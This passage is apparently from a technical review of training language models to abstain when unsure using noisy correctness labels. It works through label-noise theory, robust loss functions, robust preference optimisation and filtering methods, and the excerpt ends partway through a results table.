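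Wrong answer keys have a similar effect if the student can't tell which keys are wrong. Suppose 29% of the keys in a training set were wrong, which is FutureHouse's estimate for chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam, and no wrong answer ever matched a wrong key. Then η̄ = 0.71η, which can't reach a threshold of 0.75, so the student would never answer. With the test makers' figure of 18%, it would still answer when its success probability was above 0.91.

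### Can the labels reveal their own error rates?

A developer who knew the error rates could correct for them by moving the cut-off, but the estimates would need to be fairly good. With symmetric flips at a rate of 0.3 and t = 0.75, the correct cut-off is 0.6. A developer who believed the rate was 0.2 would set it at 0.65, and the student would then answer only when its success probability was above 0.875, instead of the intended 0.75.

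Under class-conditional noise, the estimate can be made from the noisy labels themselves. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) gives a method with finite-sample guarantees. In terms of honesty labels, the method works as follows.

1. Look for a group of questions on which the supervisor marks as few answers wrong as possible, with the group making up at least some minimum share of the data.
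2. Assume that nearly every answer in that group really is right.
3. Take the share of "wrong" marks that remain as the false rejection rate.
4. Do the same with the labels swapped to find the false acceptance rate.

The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, apart from a bias that depends on how pure the group is. A smaller group is usually purer but has fewer labels to count.

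de Juan and colleagues note that assuming class-conditional noise has worked in practice even where the noise may vary. For abstention training it looks risky, because the group with the fewest "wrong" marks will consist mostly of easy questions. With the false rejection rates that Gupta and Joshi report, an estimate from the easiest quarter of problems would be about eighty times too low for the hardest quarter, where the student most needs the correction.

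Could a cleverer method work for noise that varies by question? Im and Grigas prove that none can without clean labels or further assumptions. Their proof constructs two worlds with different truths and identical labels. Each has three kinds of question: the model always gets the first kind right and always gets the second kind wrong. Only the third kind differs:

- In one world, the model answers these correctly two times in three, and the supervisor rejects a quarter of the right answers. The graded success probability is ⅔ · ¾ = ½.
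- In the other, the model answers correctly one time in three, and the supervisor accepts a quarter of the wrong answers. The graded success probability is ⅓ + ¼ · ⅔ = ½.

These figures set the noise parameter ρ, an upper limit on the sum of the two error rates, to 0.5. At λ = 1 the student should answer in the first world and abstain in the second, but the labels look the same in both, so more labels would not help. The questions with certain answers solve the problem in the class-conditional case, but they don't help here because the error rate on them gives no information about the error rate on the third kind.

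In the worst case, any method restricted to noisy labels has an error rate at least ρ/16 above the best possible, however large the sample. The construction adapts easily to other thresholds. For example, if a model's answers are graded correct 60% of the time, the model could be right 80% of the time with a supervisor that rejects a quarter of its right answers, or right 60% of the time with a perfect supervisor. At t = 0.75, the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

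Im and Grigas also show that plain training on the noisy labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ once the sample is large. They conclude that plain training is already optimal, in the sense that no method can improve on an error proportional to ρ. But 3ρ is 48 times the lower bound of ρ/16, so one method could still have a much lower error than another on a real dataset.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, sharpen this result. They measure how much signal a noisy label keeps on each question, which for two labels is the ratio (η̄ − ½)/(η − ½), or zero if η and η̄ fall on opposite sides of one half. The unavoidable error depends on the share of questions where this signal is weak or absent, not on the total amount of noise. A supervisor could therefore make many errors without harm if none of them moved a question across one half. They also find that ignoring the noise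 is close to the best strategy in the worst case. They support this with leading results on photographs mislabelled by people, using a simple classifier on features that a network had learned without labels.

The advice to ignore label noise applies when the goal is accuracy, which for two labels means a threshold of one half. It does not carry over to a stricter threshold. At t = 0.75, a student trained without correcting for symmetric label flips at a rate of 0.3 never answers, while one corrected for the known rate recovers the correct rule exactly.

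The remaining option is to have experts check some of the labels. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) estimates the error rates on a small expert-checked set, uses them to shift the cut-off, and adds a safety margin on both sides. The questions nearest the boundary fall inside this margin and remain ambiguous, so they are the last to get a trustworthy label. Either experts label them, or the program draws a new random label for each one in every round of training, using its estimate of the true probability. The paper's cut-off is for a threshold of one half, but the same correction works for other thresholds.

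### Flips far from the boundary can do more harm

With a threshold of one half, errors at the boundary may be less harmful than other errors, despite what the name "boundary-consistent" suggests, because a wrong decision there adds almost nothing to the expected loss.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) compares several patterns of label noise on artificial data with up to ten classes. In one pattern, labels were most likely to be flipped near the true boundary between classes, and in another, far from it. The second pattern did the most harm in both theory and experiments, because a cluster of flips far from the true boundary creates a false one. The paper describes this harmful case as noise that "targets decision boundaries", which could be misread as noise near the true boundary. It significantly lowered a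 small neural network's accuracy with only 10% or 20% of labels flipped. Uniform noise did little harm until most labels were wrong, and with ten classes its theoretical tipping point is 90%. Honesty labels have only two classes, for which the same formula gives 50%, so abstention training can tolerate much less uniform noise.

Their results on photographs are less dramatic. They compared noise that depended on the individual image with noise that depended only on its class, using four training methods designed to cope with label noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy stayed between about 86% and 91% with 20% noise of either kind. At 40%, image-dependent noise usually lowered accuracy by a few points more, though one method did better under it. The image-dependent noise was based on visual similarity rather than distance from the true boundary, so these experiments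 don't directly test the worst pattern.

In abstention training, a label flipped far from the boundary marks something the student clearly knows as unknown, or the reverse. This can happen when the answer key is wrong on a topic the student has mastered. If such errors cluster, say in one branch of chemistry where the key's writers relied on an outdated textbook, the student could learn to decline the whole branch. The same number of scattered errors might average out. When the threshold is not one half, errors near it matter too, because even perfectly symmetric ones shift the rule.

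### Where the assumptions fail

A single wrong answer key violates the theory's assumption that ρ₁(x) + ρ₋₁(x) < 1 on every question. The supervisor then rejects every right answer to that question, so ρ₁(x) = 1 and the formula reduces to η̄(x) = ρ₋₁(x) · (1 − η(x)). The graded success probability now falls as the model improves, and no choice of cut-off can correct for this. In the physics question whose key gives −√2, a model that always gave the correct answer, 2 − √2, would score zero, while one that repeated the key writer's arithmetic mistake would score perfectly. The previous examples hide this problem because they average over many questions that look alike to the student, only some of which have wrong keys.

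The results about the best rule assume a student that can represent any rule. Menon and colleagues analyze a linear classifier under one particular loss function (the formula that turns errors into a training signal). Each example counts in proportion to 1 − 2f(x), where f(x) is the probability that its label is flipped. An easy question with perfect labels has a weight of 1, and a hard one with a flip probability of 0.45 has a weight of 0.1. A student that can't fit both will fit the easy questions at the expense of the hard ones. Menon and colleagues expect the resulting decisions to be mostly right, but offer no guarantee. A large language model can represent far more than a linear classifier, but a few thousand training examples probably give it only a rough estimate of what it knows, and the hard questions would contribute least to that estimate.

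The most likely failure in practice seems to be noise that depends on what the supervisor finds difficult. The ranking result requires error rates that depend on the student's success probability, but a real supervisor errs on questions that are hard for the supervisor. Suppose the illustrative grader still accepts 32% of wrong answers on every problem, but rejects 0.6% of right answers on problems it finds easy and 49% on problems it finds hard. If the student's success probability is 0.9 on a problem the grader finds hard and 0.6 on one it finds easy, η̄ is 0.49 for the first and 0.72 for the second, so the labels rank the two problems in the wrong order.

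At t = 0.75, the uncorrected student would answer problems that are easy to grade once its success probability reached 0.64, which is too low, and would never answer those that are hard to grade. The correct cut-offs on η̄ are 0.83 for the easy group and 0.46 for the hard group, so no single cut-off works for both. Correcting the rule would require sorting the questions by how hard they are to grade and estimating the error rates for each group separately. This matters more as the student improves, because more of the questions it can answer will be hard to grade.

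## Can a different loss function make training robust?

A different loss function can keep many wrong labels from changing a student's yes-or-no decisions. But the best-known robust losses distort the student's probabilities, which matter whenever the abstention threshold is not one half. Corrections that preserve those probabilities require knowing the labels' error rates.

In the formulas below, p is the probability the student assigns to its answer being marked right, and p_y is the probability it assigns to the label it received, so p_y = p if the label is "right" and 1 − p if it is "wrong".

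### Why cross-entropy fits wrong labels

Most training uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when p equals the graded success probability η̄. With limited data, a large network can memorise individual labels instead of learning η̄.

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) traces the problem to the gradient, which sets how strongly each example changes the network. Cross-entropy weights each example's gradient of p_y, the probability the student gives the label, by 1/p_y. A label with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 20, and one with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of about 1. On clean data, this concentrates training on what the student has not yet learned. But a wrong label also contradicts the student's prediction, so it gets a large weight too.

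The effect is stronger in models that start out confident. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this for pretrained models that match images to text. These models' predictions are already fairly accurate, so labels that contradict them are often wrong, yet those labels produce the largest gradients. The paper proposes applying softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, two times in a row, which reduces the influence of any label that contradicts a confident prediction.

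A loss function that gives less weight to labels that contradict confident predictions also discounts correct labels that abstention training needs. Suppose a student is 95% sure of a wrong answer and the supervisor correctly marks it wrong. The label contradicts a confident prediction, just as a grading error would. Reducing its weight weakens the correction of a hallucination that abstention training is supposed to remove.

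### Symmetric losses

The classic guarantee comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a loss symmetric if, for every prediction, its values over all possible labels add up to the same constant. Mean absolute error has this property. With two labels it is 2 − 2p_y, and its two values always add up to 2. Flipping a share f of the labels at random then changes a student's average loss R to

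2f + (1 − 2f) · R.

As long as f is below one half, the student with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones.

Their guarantee is weaker if the flip rate varies between examples. It is then exact only when some student could reach zero loss on clean labels, which is impossible near the knowledge boundary, even with a perfect supervisor. Without such a student, the loss with two labels can grow from R to as much as R/(1 − 2f), where f is now the highest flip rate on any example. If the best student gets 20% of clean labels wrong, its loss is 0.4, and with f = 0.3 the bound is 1, the loss of a coin toss.

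Menon and colleagues have a stronger result on symmetric flips for students that can represent any rule. It holds for every symmetric loss, so the best such student stays the same even under boundary-consistent noise with symmetric flips.

The trouble is what that best student looks like. Its expected mean absolute error on a question is

2η̄ + (2 − 4η̄) · p,

a straight line in p. The minimum is at p = 1 if η̄ is above one half and at p = 0 if it is below. A question with η̄ = 0.51 and one with η̄ = 0.99 both end up at p = 1, so a student with a threshold of 0.75 has nothing left to compare with it.

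A calculation in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) makes it clear where the probability goes. The squared error is the sum of the squared predicted probabilities, plus 1, minus 2p_y. Only the last term depends on the label. Removing the first term makes the loss symmetric and turns it into the equivalent of mean absolute error. But the first term is also what puts the minimum of the squared error at p = η̄, so the step that makes the loss robust is the same one that destroys its calibration. (A student is calibrated if about 75% of its answers are right on the questions where it reports 0.75.)

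A developer could instead build the threshold into the loss by multiplying the loss on "wrong" labels by λ. The student then switches from p = 0 to p = 1 at η̄ = λ/(1 + λ), which is t. But the two loss values no longer add up to a constant, so the guarantee fails, and the cut-off applies to η̄ rather than η. With λ = 3 and 30% flips, this student never answers, like the uncorrected student trained with cross-entropy.

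Training with mean absolute error can also be very slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu reached at most 38.3% accuracy with it in 2,000 passes through clean data. With cross-entropy, they reached 39.9% after seven passes.

### Generalized cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, the generalized cross-entropy loss

(1 − p_y^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

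The generalized cross-entropy loss is (1 − p_y^q)/q, where p_y is the probability the student gives to the label. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it equals mean absolute error up to a constant factor. Its gradient for each example is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^q. At q = 0.7, an example whose label the student gives a probability of 0.05 has 12% of its cross-entropy weight, while one whose label gets 0.95 has 96%.

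"Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels" proves that under uniform noise, the student's loss on clean labels stays within a fixed distance of the best possible. With two labels, q = 0.7 and 30% of labels flipped, that distance is 0.25 on a loss scale of 0 to 1.43. A second bound covers class-conditional noise but assumes that zero loss on clean labels is achievable. Neither proof covers instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label varies from question to question.

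The loss also makes the student overconfident, by an amount that is easy to derive. On a question with graded success probability η̄, the expected loss is

η̄ · (1 − p^q)/q + (1 − η̄) · (1 − (1 − p)^q)/q.

Setting its derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = (η̄ / (1 − η̄))^(1/(1 − q)).

Cross-entropy, the limit as q approaches 0, leaves the odds unchanged. Setting q = 0.7 raises them to the power 1/0.3, or about 3.33. A graded success probability of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which become 1.5^3.33 ≈ 3.86, so the loss is minimized at p = 3.86/4.86 ≈ 0.79.

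On clean labels, a developer could undo this. The formula is known, so a student with an intended threshold of 0.75 could answer only when p is above 0.975. The real difficulty, again, is that η̄ = 0.6 can come from very different questions:

- The model is right 75% of the time and the supervisor flips 30% of the labels, so η̄ = 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.6. At t = 0.75, answering exactly breaks even.
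- The model is right 60% of the time and the labels are clean. At t = 0.75 it should abstain.

When 37.5% of labels are flipped, η̄ = 0.6 can even come from a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, where answering gains 0.6 points on average. Generalized cross-entropy gives p = 0.79 in all three cases, so a student that answers when p is above 0.75 always answers. Cross-entropy gives p = 0.6, so the student always abstains. No choice of q can separate the cases, because η̄ is the same in all three.

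The next table applies the formula to other values of q. For a student that answers when p exceeds 0.75, the last two columns give the success probability above which it answers. The correct entry in both columns would be 0.75.

| q | p when η̄ = 0.6 | Clean labels | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.60 | 0.75 | never answers |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
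| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 1 (mean absolute error) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Overconfidence and symmetric noise push in opposite directions here, and when 30% of labels are flipped, they cancel at q ≈ 0.63. With that q, the same student would answer cleanly labelled questions whenever its probability of success is at least 0.60. If the supervisor makes errors on hard questions but not on easy ones, any single q is wrong for at least one group.

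### Correcting the loss with known error rates

Loss correction avoids the overconfidence. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, start from a noise matrix T, which lists the probability that each true label turns into each observed one. For honesty labels T has two rows:

| True label | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 − ρ₁ | ρ₁ |
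| Wrong | ρ₋₁ | 1 − ρ₋₁ |

*Forward correction* adds the supervisor's errors to the student's prediction before comparing it with the label. If the label is "right", the loss is

−log[(1 − ρ₁) · p + ρ₋₁ · (1 − p)].

The expression in brackets is the formula for η̄ with p in place of η, so the loss is lowest when p = η. With a 30% flip rate in both directions and η̄ = 0.6, the student's loss is lowest when 0.3 + 0.4p = 0.6, which gives p = 0.75, the true success probability.

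*Backward correction* changes the loss instead of the prediction, by multiplying the vector of losses by the inverse of T. With symmetric flips at rate f, the corrected loss is

[(1 − f) · (loss for the given label) − f · (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2f).

At f = 0.3 the two weights are 1.75 and −0.75. Averaged over the supervisor's errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label, but on a single example it can be negative. If the label is "right" and p = 0.9, the corrected cross-entropy is 1.75 · 0.105 − 0.75 · 2.303 ≈ −1.54, and it falls without limit as p approaches 1. A student that memorises its training labels can therefore lower its loss indefinitely. In the experiments of Patrini and colleagues, forward correction did better than backward correction.

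Forward correction is also vulnerable to memorisation. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that if a network can memorise the whole training set, and each label is more likely to be kept than flipped, the corrected loss, like ordinary cross-entropy, is lowest when the network predicts every observed label with certainty. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes keeping the training loss above a floor, because noisy labels make some loss unavoidable. With 30% of labels flipped and no other uncertainty in them, the floor is 0.61, and a lower training loss would mean the student had started to memorise. The floor is harder to set near the knowledge boundary, where even clean labels have an unavoidable loss (0.67 at η = 0.6).

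Both proofs assume class-conditional noise and a known T. Patrini and colleagues estimate T from examples whose true label is nearly certain, and they call this estimation the bottleneck. A poor estimate can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, Zhang and Sabuncu got 55% accuracy from forward correction with the true T and 31% with an estimated one.

A developer could use different error rates for each question in the forward formula, and if those rates were correct, the student would still recover η. But Im and Grigas proved that a developer cannot learn such rates from labels alone. Patrini and colleagues wrote in 2016 that little was known about noise that depends on the input.

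### Peer loss

Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, wanted to avoid estimating error rates at all. Their loss takes each example in three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary loss on the example's own label.
2. Draw two other examples at random, and compute the loss of the student's prediction for the first against the label of the second.
3. Subtract the second number from the first.

A student that always predicts "right" because most labels are "right" does equally well on matched and mismatched pairs, so it gains nothing. Liu and Guo prove that the expected peer loss on noisy labels is the expected peer loss on clean labels times 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁. The error rates only rescale the loss, so the best student stays the same and training doesn't require knowing the rates. The proof covers class-conditional noise with unequal rates, which the basic guarantee for symmetric losses does not. However,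 it requires each class's error rate to be the same on every question, and Liu and Guo leave instance-dependent noise to future work.

Peer loss gave good results on small tabular datasets in 2019. On the Splice dataset, with balanced classes and 40% of labels flipped, it reached 82% accuracy, compared with 63% for cross-entropy and 75% for a backward-type correction that used the true error rates. But on the Image dataset, with unbalanced classes and error rates of 20% and 40%, peer loss reached 67% and the same correction reached 76%.

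Liu and Guo show that the yes-or-no version of peer loss minimises the sum of two error rates, one among truly right answers and one among truly wrong ones. A short calculation shows that an abstaining student trained this way would answer when η(x) is above its average accuracy over the training questions. A model that is right on 47% of them would get a threshold of 0.47, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer. Putting a weight on the term that peer loss subtracts moves the threshold, but the correct weight again depends on the labels' error rates.

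Liu and Guo suggest tuning that weight on held-out data, which can be noisy too. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) note that robust losses still overfit or underfit in many settings. They find that accuracy on held-out noisy labels is a good guide to when a classifier is at its best, so it can be used to decide when to stop training. Their theory predicts this only for symmetric noise, but it also worked with other kinds in their experiments.

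However, accuracy corresponds to a threshold of one half. In the earlier example with λ = 3 and evenly spread success probabilities, the best rule earned 0.125 points per question. If 30% of the labels were flipped, its measured score would be −0.1. A student that always abstains scores 0 and would look better, so a developer who stopped training at the best noisy score would keep the wrong student.

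### Adding an "abstain" class

The *deep abstaining classifier* lets the student decline during training. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, added one output to an image classifier, for "abstain", and no training example has that label. Let a be the probability of abstaining and H the cross-entropy on the ordinary classes after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The loss is

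(1 − a) · H + α · log(1/(1 − a)).

Abstaining reduces the first term and increases the second in proportion to α. Suppose α is fixed and H is the lowest cross-entropy the classifier can reach on a given kind of image. The loss is then lowest if the classifier never abstains when H is below α, and otherwise abstains with probability 1 − α/H.

The loss depends only on H, which rises both when the classifier is ignorant and when the labels are noisy, so we can't tell from the classifier declining which is the cause. With ten classes, H is log 10 ≈ 2.3 if the labels are random, even when the pictures are clear, and it is also 2.3 if the labels are correct but the pictures show nothing recognisable.

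In two experiments, Thulasidasan and colleagues deliberately added label noise to STL-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. In the first, they put a smudge on 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. The classifier learned to abstain on nearly all smudged test images. In one example, it abstained on a smudged picture but classified the same picture correctly without the smudge. In the second experiment, they randomised the labels of all the monkey pictures. The classifier then abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. Maps of its internal activity showed that it was responding to the features of monkeys, so it had learned to recognise monkeys and abstain on them.

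Declining was sensible there because the networks were trained from scratch and could not learn from random labels which name belonged to a monkey. An ordinary network trained on the same labels got only about 20% of the monkeys right, often with high confidence. A language model, however, has learned most of its facts before abstention training begins. If the supervisor misgrades a subject that the model knows, declining questions about it is over-abstention.

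The abstention rate is also unstable. Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that the rate drifts to 0 or 1 if α is fixed and training goes on long enough, so they raise α gradually. Even then, with a small enough learning rate, the classifier eventually memorises the random labels and stops abstaining.

In a large medical application, the causes of a classifier's errors were hard to tell apart afterwards. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, trained a classifier that could decline to answer on 1.04 million cancer pathology reports, and required about 97% accuracy on the reports it did not decline. For tissue type, which has 599 classes, accuracy rose from 79% to 97%, but the classifier declined 79% of the reports. They then analysed which words had driven its predictions in about 13,000 reports for each of two cancers, and traced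 errors to label noise, missing information, conflicting evidence and overlapping classes. In one case, the report described a ductal carcinoma and the classifier predicted that, but the official label was a mixed type, possibly because the registrar had seen other documents.

Later work has mostly applied the same idea in new settings. In *RISAN*, Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) used a different loss to train two-class classifiers that can abstain, and reported that they were robust to label noise. *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) extends the approach to outlining structures in medical images.

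### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work reuses the older losses. *NLKI* (2025) fine-tunes small visual question-answering models on data with 10% to 30% wrong labels, and switches from cross-entropy to a generalized or mixed loss after two passes through the data. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) applies forward correction to next-token prediction. It assumes class-conditional noise and uses a noise matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary.

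Most of the work is on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses where a supervisor has marked one as better. Several groups listed by An and colleagues have used it for abstention, marking "I don't know" as better when the model's own answer is wrong. A wrong honesty label then flips the pair, so that the worse response is marked as better.

DPO takes the change in the log-odds of one response over another since training began, multiplies it by a constant β, and converts the result to p, the probability that the first response is better. It then applies cross-entropy to p. If the supervisor prefers the answer over "I don't know" with probability η̄, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of answering are (η̄/(1 − η̄))^(1/β) times what they were before training. With β = 0.1, a common value, and η̄ = 0.6, that factor is about 58, so a model that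 previously answered half the time would now answer 98% of the time. DPO therefore sharpens the model's behaviour as much as generalized cross-entropy with q = 1 − β, even without a robust loss.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard robust version of DPO, often called rDPO, which uses backward correction with a single flip rate for all pairs. The guide gives a range of 5% to 20% for most human annotation. An alternative, cDPO, smooths the labels, also with one rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses symmetric losses instead and proves that they still improve the model. Learning which response is better can be enough for ordinary preferences, but abstention at t = 0.75 also requires knowing how much better it is.

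*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces FA-DPO, which applies forward correction with a separate flip probability for each pair of responses. A small logistic model predicts that probability from the responses' lengths, how improbable they are under the language model, and the strength of that model's preference between them. Training alternates between the logistic model and the language model.

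They flipped up to 40% of the pairs in two preference datasets and measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly. The table gives the results with 40% flips.

| Model and data | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
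| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

Without added flips, DPO scored 98.9% and 68.2% in the first two rows, so FA-DPO seems to have completely undone the damage from the flips. The two methods with a single flip rate hardly helped.

This is the closest existing test of a robust loss under instance-dependent noise, but the noise was unusually easy to correct. Xu and colleagues generated it with a logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every pair that scored above a cut-off. Once the student has learned to recognise the pairs that are certain to be flipped, those pairs are as informative as clean ones. They did make correction harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Before adding noise to UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs whose two responses had similar quality scores (about 31% of the training set),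 which are the counterpart of questions at the knowledge boundary.

The theory behind FA-DPO has a gap in the same place, because it doesn't cover training that starts with both the preferences and the flip probabilities wrong. One theorem guarantees that training recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate, and another guarantees that the flip probabilities converge quickly if the preferences are already accurate.

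*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes one of two methods from October 2026 that avoid modelling the flips. It keeps full weight on every pair whose label matches the model's preference and adjusts only the pairs where they differ. In the paper's tests with 10% to 30% flipped labels, the model's win rate did not fall as flips increased, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO on clean labels. The proof that the method finds the flipped pairs again leaves out close calls, because it applies only above a certain margin between the responses. The proof also assumes a starting model that already points in the right direction.

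Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. They remove or down-weight the K pairs with the most influence on training. Their bounds hold for any set of up to K flips, including flips concentrated at the boundary. But the bounds limit the gradient error for a simplified model, and do not show whether the trained model's threshold is right.

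None of these studies trains a language model to abstain using training labels whose errors cluster near the limit of the model's knowledge. *PORT* (2026) reviews robust versions of DPO and groups them into smoothing, filtering and reweighting methods, all of which are meant to produce better preferences.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) measures abstention with noisy labels, though without a robust loss. It uses a set of graded answers to choose a confidence cut-off that keeps a model's error rate under a limit. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, randomly flipping 10% of those grades cut the share of questions answered from 85% to 8.5%. Violations of the limit fell from 11% to zero, and the paper presents this caution as desirable. The caution depends on the kind of grading error, because random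 flips make a mostly accurate model look worse than it is, which raises the cut-off. If the errors had all been wrong answers graded as correct, the model would have looked better than it was, and the cut-off would have fallen.

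## Does discarding doubtful examples help?

A developer who can't correct a doubtful label can leave it out of training. In tests on language models, this has raised a combined score for answering and abstaining by a few points. In other tests, it has made a student model nearly as accurate as one trained on correct labels. But this filtering removes mostly hard questions, so the student gets little training on questions near the limit of what it knows.

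A filter only has to pick out the labels that are more likely to be wrong, without estimating the error rate on each question. Suppose 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones. That leaves 560 right labels and 60 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 30% to about 10%.

The main risk of discarding doubtful examples is that hard examples and mislabelled ones look alike. A label that contradicts a confident prediction may wrongly reject a correct answer or correctly reject a hallucination, and the loss is the same in both cases. A filter that drops both removes labelling errors, but also examples that would have taught the model not to hallucinate.

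### Small-loss selection

The classic filter drops the examples with the largest loss. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first and memorise individual labels later. Early in training, a label with a small loss is therefore more likely to be right. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, used this to train two networks side by side:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example in a small batch.
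2. Each picks the examples with the smallest losses.
3. Each network then trains on the examples that the other one picked.

The share of examples dropped grows from zero to the noise rate, which is assumed to be known, over the first ten passes through the data. Exchanging examples between networks keeps each one from reinforcing its own selection mistakes.

When Han and colleagues switched 45% of the labels in each class of CIFAR-10 to one other class, co-teaching raised accuracy from 49.5% to 72.6%. With 20% of labels flipped at random, co-teaching reached 82.3% and forward correction reached 84.6%. On handwritten digits with 45% of labels wrong, accuracy was 88% when they dropped 45% of the data, 98% when they dropped 56%, and 69% when they dropped 68%.

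All this noise depended only on an image's class. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) gives a theoretical explanation of why the method works for such noise. If the network is already close to the right answer, correct labels have smaller losses than incorrect ones, but only among examples with the same observed label. The paper therefore recommends selecting within each label separately. A model that has always answered gives "I don't know" a very low probability at first, and therefore a high loss, so selecting from answers and abstentions together would discard the abstention examples first.

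Small-loss selection is less reliable when the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) found that wrong labels remained among the small-loss examples on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that, on skin images with 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training, because their losses were higher than those of most mislabelled images. Its accuracy on both classes was zero.

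One response is to make rarely chosen examples more likely to be selected for training. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) does this for examples with large losses, because the correctly labelled ones help the network generalise. It does so cautiously, because these can be hard to tell from mislabelled ones.

Small-loss selection also distorts the student's probabilities. Suppose the supervisor is perfect and a calibrated student keeps only labels to which it gives a probability above 0.7. This removes all questions with a success probability between 0.3 and 0.7. For a question at 0.72, it keeps the "right" labels and removes the "wrong" ones, so further training pushes the student's estimate towards 1. If the threshold for answering is 0.75, the student should abstain on that question, but it will now answer.

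### When a label is provably the best one

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, proposed a filter supported by a proof. They call an example *distilled* if its label is the one the best possible classifier would assign. For honesty labels and a threshold of one half, that label is "right" when η(x) is above one half and "wrong" when it is below.

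Suppose the false rejection rate never exceeds R on any question and the false acceptance rate never exceeds A. Then

- if η̄(x) > (1 + A)/2, the best label is "right";
- if η̄(x) < (1 − R)/2, the best label is "wrong".

The proof uses the fact that the graded success probability η̄ rises with η and equals (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₋₁)/2 at η = ½. That value is always between (1 − R)/2 and (1 + A)/2, so η is above ½ if η̄ is above this range and below ½ if η̄ is below it. In practice, the developer estimates η̄ by fitting a model to the noisy labels, gives each question whose estimate falls outside the range its best label (whatever its original label was), and sets the rest aside.

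The test excludes the boundary by construction. With R = A = 0.3, it sets aside every question with η̄ between 0.35 and 0.65. If the supervisor actually flips 30% of labels, these questions have true success probabilities from 0.125 to 0.875. They make up three quarters of all questions if the true probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

One-sided label errors make the filter discard examples unevenly. With the 49% false rejection rate that Gupta and Joshi report for the hardest quarter of problems, and no false acceptances, the cut-offs are 0.255 and 0.5. A question from that quarter is then labelled "right" only if η is above 0.98, and "wrong" whenever η is below 0.5. The filter discards the questions in between, all of which the model should answer, so training on the remaining hard examples would mostly teach it to abstain.

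The same argument works for other thresholds. Answering is certainly the best choice if η̄ > t + A(1 − t), and abstaining is certainly the best choice if η̄ < (1 − R)t. At t = 0.75 and R = A = 0.3, the cut-offs are 0.825 and 0.525. But symmetric flips at a rate of 0.3 keep η̄ at or below 0.7, so no question could meet the cut-off for answering.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a model trained only on these examples may not converge to the best rule, even with unlimited data. They propose picking a few of the excluded examples at random, having people label them correctly, and reweighting the training set so that those few represent the whole excluded region.

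They tested this on two small image datasets, averaging over 1,000 trials. The table gives accuracy at the highest noise level, where each error rate could be as high as 50%.

| Training data | UCI Image | Handwritten 6s and 8s |
|---|---|---|
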